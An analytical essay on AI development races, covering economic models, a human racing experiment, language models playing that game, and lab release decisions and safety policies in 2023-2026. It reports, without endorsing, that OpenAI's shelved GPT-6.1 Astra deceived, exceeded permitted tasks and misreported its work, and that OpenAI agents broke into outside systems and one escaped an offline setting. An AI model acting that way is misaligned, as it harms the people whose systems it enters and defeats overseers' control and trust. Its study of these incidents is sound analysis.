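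Gan measures haste by the safety gain that labs require before they accept another month of delay. At racing speed, one more month would reduce a lab's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.083, but the labs still do not wait. Under a common rule, they would wait for a reduction of only 0.0025, which is their monthly discount rate. A lab that did not care about winning but counted only a third of the hazard it added would require three times as much, or 0.0075. Competition to win accounts for the rest of the gap between 0.0025 and 0.083.

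How much of the required reduction is due to the contest depends on which cause one removes first. Without the contest, the required reduction falls from 0.083 to 0.0075. If the contest remained but each lab had to count all the hazard it created, the figure would fall only to about 0.028. The two causes magnify each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger triples the weight it gives to winning.

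Racing carries a higher chance of catastrophe than the common rule, and removing the contest first closes more than 90% of that gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%.

These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chooses how strongly they respond to the contest to produce that figure. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any haste that the model's other causes don't explain, even if the real reason was something else, such as a wish to look capable to investors.

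In the model, all labs are alike and each chooses one research share for the whole period, so the model can't show how a lab changes course after falling behind. It does show that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down less than they would under the rule. If every lab immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule.

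Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no speed limit or penalties. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety, but even if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

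That conclusion leaves out evaluators, since Gan's labs have no customers or investors to satisfy. If an audit showed customers or investors which labs were careful, they might move their money away from the careless ones, which could make a lab reluctant to rush. But they might instead be more impressed by speed.

### An AI race with human players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them anonymously in a simple AI race. Each participant represented a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

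A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more points, and each point was worth two pence.

| Player's choice | Points if the rival is safe | Points if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, or each player received 50 if they tied. Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, for example, a winner who had made half their choices unsafely had a 30% chance of losing everything.

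Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, and that a person's choice of gamble in a separate task would be related to how often they played unsafely. Neither prediction held. Participants played unsafely 56% of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. After seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap. Participants under that cap played unsafely 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups.

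### What position did to the players' choices

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed. They estimated how a player's next choice depended on the gap between the players and on what each had done in the previous round. Each additional step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296), a result that narrowly met the 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048). When they left out each player's first choice of the race, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

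This coefficient applies only after a round in which both players chose safe development. If the player's own last choice had been unsafe, the effect of position changed by +0.466, which reversed its direction. The table adds up the estimates for each situation. The last column shows how a player's chance of choosing unsafe development would change from 50% if they were one step further ahead.

| Previous round | Combined coefficient | Chance of an unsafe choice |
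|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Falling behind went with more unsafe play mainly when both players had just been careful. When players had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimates suggest that falling behind went with less unsafe play, although the paper does not test whether these combined effects differ from zero. More than half of all choices were unsafe, so the headline result does not describe the usual situation. In simpler analyses, which assumed that position had the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafely.

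One reason for the mixed results is that unsafe choices put players ahead. People who like to play unsafely will often be in the lead and will probably keep doing so, which makes leading look like a cause of carelessness. This could hide a real tendency for players to take more risk when they fall behind. Including each player's first choice in the analysis partly controls for their general inclination to play unsafely, which may be why the effect of position then became stronger. But a single decision is a crude measure of that inclination.

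The registered plan also included a different statistical model, which allowed some pairs to be more inclined to play unsafely than others. This model gave almost the same coefficient for position, −0.286, but the result was not quite significant (p = 0.064).

A player's choice was more clearly linked to the rival's last move than to position. If a player who had just chosen safely had a 50% chance of choosing unsafely after a safe move by the rival, that chance would be about 65% after an unsafe one. In the model that allowed for differences between pairs, the association was less than half as large and again just missed significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as proof of cause.

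### Unsafe play costs a loser nothing

Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the effect of position as a fear of falling behind. The rules of the game suggest another explanation. An unsafe choice always earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in the same round, and only winners and tied winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra points without risk.

A player who expected to win had much more to lose. Suppose a race will last ten rounds and a player is sure to win about 110 points in total. One more unsafe choice raises the chance of losing everything by a tenth of the cap. With a cap of 10%, that reduces the player's average total by 1.1 points, slightly less than the choice earns. The reduction is 6.6 points with a cap of 60% and 9.9 with a cap of 90%. Under either of the higher caps, a selfish player with no fear of losing would therefore make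 safe choices when ahead and unsafe ones when behind.

With a cap of 90%, a player could do better by losing on purpose. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses unsafe development, a player who does the same will tie, with 68 points and a 90% chance of losing them, for an average of 6.8. A player who chooses safe development in the first round and unsafe development afterwards finishes half a step behind but keeps 16.6 points for certain, while the winner averages only 11.8. Fernández Domingos and Han point out in their supplementary analysis that staying slightly behind is safer than winning when the risk is this high.

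A player who fell behind and then chose unsafe development may have been trying to catch up, as Cabral's follower does, or may have given up on winning and taken the extra points. Both motives lead to the same choices here, so the experiment can't show that anyone was afraid of falling behind.

Participants may not have calculated this carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. With strong imitation, it predicts unsafe play 98% of the time when the cap is 60% and 2% when it is 90%, yet participants behaved the same way under both caps. The model resembles the human data only when imitation is so weak, and experimentation so common, that the best strategy has little advantage. If participants largely ignored a large change in the risk to winners, they may also have overlooked that losers faced no risk.

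A different version of the game could separate the explanations. In it, the setback would apply to both players, whoever won, and unsafe choices would bring extra speed but no extra points. A player who was behind would then gain from an unsafe choice only by catching up. If players who were behind still chose unsafe development more often than those ahead, the desire to catch up would be a much more convincing explanation.

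Applying the results to AI companies requires the same caution. A company that is behind can still lose customers, staff or a lawsuit if it rushes out a dangerous system. The players' risk-taking also did not come from concern for their careers, because nobody in the experiment judged their ability or decided their future pay, and the winner of a race gained nothing beyond the points.

### Language models in the same race

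Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In the main comparison, each of seven commercial models played against another copy of itself. The researchers also trained a statistical program to predict each group's choices from five facts: the gap between the players, each player's last move, the round and the risk cap. They then measured how much the predictions relied on each fact.

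| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Share of the prediction due to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% |
| Humans | 56% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices almost as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on its rival's previous move. Claude Opus 5's choices did not depend on the gap at all. They depended on the risk much more than people's did, with almost all of them unsafe when the cap was 10% and almost none when it was 90%.

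The last column does not show whether a model took more risks when ahead or behind, and some of its figures mean little. GPT-5-nano has the largest share, but it made so few unsafe choices that there was little to predict. When Pham and colleagues gave its safe and unsafe choices equal weight, the program did no better than guessing at telling them apart.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before interpreting a model's choices as strategy. Their detailed check used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and could always look up the points for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race from earlier moves only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The seven commercial models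 may have done better or worse.

Knowing the rules was evidently not enough for Qwen to play the game well. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. Most of the difference appeared after the first round, as early choices affected later ones.

Pham and colleagues also reran the analysis of the human data and got almost exactly the original coefficients, including −0.295 for position. This confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence that falling behind makes people less careful, because the data came from the same participants.

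A further set of races had three to five players and used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, as the fear of falling behind would predict. But when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the pattern reversed, and GPT-5-nano played unsafely 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that the players who made the most unsafe choices had simply moved into the lead, a problem that also complicates the human results.

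When the prompt did not describe the executive, GPT-5.4-nano played unsafely 84% to 87% of the time, whatever its position in the race. When the prompt described a cautious executive, it almost never played unsafely, and with a bold one it almost always did. Across all the models that Pham and colleagues tested with such descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. For the two small models, the rate of unsafe play differed by at most 13 points between first and last place.

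## 2023 to 2026: release decisions by leading and trailing AI developers

Real AI companies, unlike the players in these races, have many people judging their ability. Investors decide whether to fund the next generation of models, businesses choose whose models to build on, researchers choose where to work, and governments decide which developers to give contracts. Before a model is released, these evaluators know little about it beyond what the developer tells them. After release, testers compare it with its rivals within days, and huge numbers of people try it themselves.

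For a company, the equivalent of being fired is failing to raise money, losing its staff or having to sell itself. Inflection, an American start-up, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. In March 2024, less than two weeks after Inflection released a new model, Microsoft hired two of the start-up's three founders and most of its staff.

When a developer releases a model, it risks both its reputation for building powerful models and its reputation for keeping them under control. A powerful model that misbehaves can improve the first and damage the second.

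### Why a delay reveals something too

Unlike Holmström's manager, who could protect her reputation by proposing nothing, an AI developer usually can't protect its reputation by releasing nothing, because people are waiting for its next model and will wonder why it is late.

Suppose 100 developers each have a model due for release, and half of them are good at building powerful models. Ten developers in each half discover a serious safety problem. Another 5 of the good developers and 20 of the others find that their model is disappointing. All 45 delay, and the other 55 release on time.

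| What evaluators see | Good developers | Other developers | Reputation for building powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on time | 35 | 20 | 0.64 |
| Delay, proven safety problem | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Delay, proven disappointing model | 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Delay, reason unknown | 15 | 30 | 0.33 |

If nobody can check the reason for a delay, every developer with a disappointing model will blame safety. A developer with a real safety problem then gets a reputation of 0.33 by waiting and 0.64 by releasing, at least until the problem is discovered. An outside evaluator who could confirm the reason would reduce the reputation lost through an honest delay from 0.30 to 0.14.

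### What the models predict

The predictions depend both on how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals and on how close it is to losing its funding or its staff. These are separate because a developer can trail its rivals without being in danger of closing, or lead them while short of money.

| Position | Predicted behavior | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Delays a release when tests find a problem | Releasing a model with known serious problems when no rival is close |
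| Narrow lead | Shortens its tests, unless it expects rivals to hold back too | Long delays while rivals press on |
| Middle of the field, with some doubt about its future | Does what most rivals do | Regular departures from common practice |
| Far behind and running out of money or staff | Hurried or unusual releases with fewer safeguards | Long delays for safety when its survival is in doubt |

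The first two rows come mostly from the race models and would hold even if everyone knew each developer's exact ability. The third row follows Zwiebel's model, in which middling managers conform so that evaluators can measure them accurately. The last row follows from the threshold formula.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a convenient measure of which developers are ahead technically. The index does not measure how much money a developer has or how loyal its customers are.

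### Google's hurried chatbot

Google had a good reputation and a very profitable search engine to protect. It had built a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not released it widely. That December, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so the company had to be more conservative.

Two months later, on February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became widely known. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the leading model on Epoch's index.

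Google was behind in chatbots, and the simplest explanation for its behavior is that it was protecting its advertising revenue, which paid for nearly everything else and which it would lose if people began asking ChatGPT their questions. It was not gambling for resurrection, since Alphabet had made a profit of about $60 billion the year before.

Reputation is a second possible explanation. Before ChatGPT, no company had a popular chatbot, so nobody thought less of Google for not having one. Afterwards, a company that held back from releasing one looked as if it couldn't build it. The managers in Chen's paper similarly launch weak projects because holding back would make them look incapable.

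The timing slightly favors this second explanation. Google announced Bard six weeks before the public could use it and one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine. An announcement without a product brings in little revenue, but investors learn from it that the company has something to show. The Bard announcement might also have persuaded some users to wait instead of switching.

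### Late safety documents

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. A missing or late card is one sign that the developer rushed the release.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a model card, which it published six weeks later. It had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety policy. This looks like a trailing developer cutting corners, though xAI was behind more commercially than technically. It had far fewer customers than OpenAI, but Grok 4 matched or beat the best models on several public tests.

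Developers nearer the front acted similarly that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when it led a popular ranking based on users' votes, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not one of its most advanced. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Meta, which was behind all of them, published a model card for Llama 4 on the day of its release.

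These few cases show no clear link between falling behind and publishing late. OpenAI's shorter reviews fit the prediction for a leader whose rivals are close. The late cards could also be a case of sharing the blame, because a developer loses little reputation by publishing late if its best-known rivals do the same. However, a developer that published a card late may have tested the model thoroughly and been slow to write up the results.

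New laws will make AI developers' governance frameworks less informative about how much the developers value looking careful, since a developer may publish one because the law requires it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law on transparency in advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

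OpenAI was at or near the front in September 2026, when its GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch's index. It had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it would not. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done.

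Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

OpenAI's decision fits the prediction for a developer with a clear lead. But Anthropic was a close competitor, and a leader with a close competitor should be tempted to hurry unless it expects its rivals to hold back. OpenAI had some reason to expect that, since Anthropic had publicly called for a slower pace earlier in the month.

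The test results may be enough to explain why OpenAI paused the release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes a trade-off in training. The new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model was also harder to keep within its limits. A business might reasonably refuse to buy an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing it, whatever anyone thought of the company's ability. OpenAI could also still sell GPT-6 Astra.

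The model also came at the end of a summer of security incidents at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Another of its models got into an Australian health database. On September 20, an agent meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. After so many incidents, another would have done unusual damage to OpenAI's reputation for controlling its models. It would also have been unusually good evidence of a real danger, so the incidents support both explanations.

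Decisions that outsiders would not normally see can help show whether a developer cares mainly about appearances. Such a developer would be expected to be careful with public releases and less careful inside the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that escaped in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

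OpenAI then introduced monitoring that checks every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and adds about 20% to its computing costs. It required this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its more capable models. It also paused about two weeks of such training. After the September incident, it stopped training its most powerful models, and stopped letting them use outside tools, until it had better precautions.

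These measures cost a great deal and affected work that customers never see, which counts against the idea that OpenAI was only protecting its image. But OpenAI took them after the incidents became public, or announced them along with the incidents, so it knew people were watching.

The decision did not stop OpenAI from releasing other models. OpenAI's *Safety* page (2026) lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and the announcement of a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. It also lists GPT-6.1 Sol among the company's latest models. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to look cautious after the summer, it could have held these back too. Releasing them suggests that it was responding to what it found in each model, although these models may also have posed less risk to its reputation than a flagship designed to work with little supervision.

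### Meta waits

On September 15, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes Muse as Meta's personal AI agent. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so the delay he described suggests that trailing developers don't always take the risk of releasing as soon as they can.

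The delay is much weaker evidence against the threshold formula, which predicts that people will gamble on long shots when they are about to lose their position. Meta was behind its competitors but nowhere near shutting down, because its advertising business could pay for its AI research through many disappointing models.

Meta's wealth may even have made it more careful. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg gives legal and financial liability as a reason for developers to prevent harm. Suppose an agent released early has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, for which its developer must pay. Meta's expected loss would be $200 million. A start-up with $500 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $10 million. If an early release were worth $50 million to either company, the start-up would go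 ahead and Meta would wait. Limited liability led the owners of insolvent savings banks to gamble for the same reason, and it would make a poor trailing developer reckless and a rich one cautious even if nobody cared about reputation.

Zuckerberg also argued that AI companies' success would increasingly depend on trust and alignment (how well a model does what people intend). On this view, the delay was a way to compete. A follower who can't catch up by building a more powerful model might do better to offer a more trustworthy one, much as Cabral's follower takes a different path from the leader. But Anthropic already marketed itself on safety, so Meta would not have been alone in taking this path.

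Muse may simply not have been ready. Zuckerberg gave his reason afterwards, in the same week his rivals were calling for a slowdown, and his post included no test results. As the earlier example shows, a developer with a disappointing model has a strong incentive to call its delay a safety decision. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra was more convincing because the company admitted specific faults and said the new model was worse than the old one in some ways.

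### Anthropic's promise to wait if it is ahead

Two companies have safety rules that take their competitors' actions into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle the risk of catastrophe from its models. The 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced it with commitments that depend on other developers' actions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists three of these commitments.

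| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
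| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". "Highly capable" is also a high bar, roughly meaning that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. News reports that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead need qualifying. Without such a lead, Anthropic now promises to pause only if its competitors have strong safety measures, but it may still choose to pause if they don't. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, and version 3.4 says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

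Anthropic's reason is that one careful developer can't make the world safe alone. It says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's leader reasons similarly, slowing down only when it expects that to reduce the danger.

Both commitments are fragile, whatever Anthropic's intentions. The first depends on clear evidence about competitors, who keep their best work secret. If Anthropic can't tell how close they are, it has no obligation to wait, so secrecy at one developer weakens restraint at another. The second depends on every competitor with such a model being careful. If there were five of them and each had an independent 90% chance of making a strong safety argument, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59%.

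*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports another argument for the change. Under the old policy, once Anthropic declared that a model had reached a higher level of capability, it would have had to adopt very expensive protections or even pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to make the declaration, much as Holmström's manager had an incentive not to mention a project that would expose her to judgment. Removing the automatic penalty should make honest reports easier, but it also removes some of the pressure to have protections ready in time.

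The change probably hurt Anthropic's reputation among people who care most about safety. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some of them to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepts that many people had understood it as a binding promise to pause even if competitors didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Readers who commented on the piece disagreed about what some earlier writing on such commitments had implied.

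A company that cared only about looking careful would have had good reason to leave the old promise in place as long as it required no sacrifice. Anthropic may have cared more about competing, or about its reputation with investors, who had less reason to like the promise. It may also have preferred to admit the exception early, because breaking the promise later would have looked much worse.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

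Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, the company may require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, regardless of which company is ahead. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

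OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed the same conditions when it announced the clause. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line that introduces them, in which OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements. The conditions do rule out the crudest kind of race to the bottom, because OpenAI can't relax its rules in secret or all the way to a rival's level.

OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards leave some room for a slower decline in standards. Suppose its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could lower its standard to 70% and still be stricter. If the rival then fell to 40%, OpenAI could go down to 50%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The condition is also easiest to meet when the rival is most careless, because people who want to misuse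 AI can then get what they need from the rival.

The clause could limit the damage to OpenAI's reputation if something went wrong. A developer that relaxed its rules alone would take all the blame, whereas one that followed a more careless rival could point to that rival. The clause could have this effect even if OpenAI wrote it purely to deal with a world in which the danger had already spread.

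OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level of danger. On August 18, 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework because GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and by September 3 it had announced that the model had done so. OpenAI's website lists no new version among its safety announcements from October 7 to November 9.

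### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call and made the same promise for OpenAI. According to Infobae, OpenAI was about to go public.

Reputational herding could explain this. Once Anthropic had made the promise, a developer that refused to do the same would seem to have something to hide, and new investors would be comparing the two companies closely. The speed of the reply fits this explanation, because a day is a short time to reconsider a policy.

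But OpenAI already had its own reasons to agree. Models from both companies had broken into other organizations' systems that summer, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August, weeks before Amodei's call. Two companies with similar evidence may reach the same conclusion without either copying the other. Scharfstein and Stein's second manager, by contrast, copies the first even though his own forecast favors the opposite choice. OpenAI had disclosed no evidence against having evaluators.

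A developer might also match a rival's promise to admit evaluators for strategic reasons. If restraint lasts only when each developer can trust the other to hold back, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, matching the promise helps make restraint possible. A company whose leaders didn't care about their reputations would have the same reason to match it.

Zuckerberg's response shows that a developer could refuse to join the others in supporting a collective slowdown. He said that Meta had not asked everyone else to slow down before it did, and that each developer could act on its own. But Meta was close to the others on outside evaluation, since he recommended independent evaluators and said that Meta already used them. Such partial agreement would be odd if companies were just copying whatever the leaders said.

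Herding would be a more likely explanation if OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Anthropic did in ways that outsiders couldn't easily compare. A company that wanted to learn from the evaluations, or to reassure its rival, would care about what the evaluators could see.

A later case shows how easily a short summary can make resemblance look like copying. On October 29, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five values such as honesty and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) says this echoes Anthropic's written "constitution" for its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy. The post says OpenAI still relied on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasized character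 and virtue, and "if anything the contrast widened".

### The company's reputation and the careers of its staff

Holmström's theory is about people, and the people who decide on a release may not want what is best for the company's reputation. Suppose a rich company has fallen behind in AI and hires an executive to catch up within two years. The company can survive another weak model, but the executive would lose his job, so he may want to rush out an unusual one that the company would do better to hold back. At a start-up that is running out of money, the founders may want to gamble while the researchers, who could easily find other jobs, worry more about having their names on a harmful product.

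Some of these people face a serious risk of dismissal, but others do not. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could not have delayed Muse for fear that shareholders would remove him. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, then brought him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board said he had not been candid with it, a complaint that has little to do with his ability to build AI. His return shows that an executive's position can depend on employees as much as on the board.

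Someone whose job is to approve releases has reason to be cautious, because people will ask who approved a model that causes harm, but few will ever learn that a model she held back would have been harmless. A sales executive has nearly the opposite incentive. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the company's public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision after hearing from the safety advisers.

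At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, and at least 200 employees see the company's full risk reports. Outside reviewers assess these reports and can publish their disagreements. This gives the officer an audience that can tell whether she was careless, and possibly whether she was too careful. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic said it narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share that widely, but the change means fewer colleagues can judge the officer's decisions.

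To tell personal motives apart from the company's, a researcher would need to know who argued for each decision and what happened to them afterwards. The public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse name the people who explained the decisions, but not anyone who wanted to release the models sooner.
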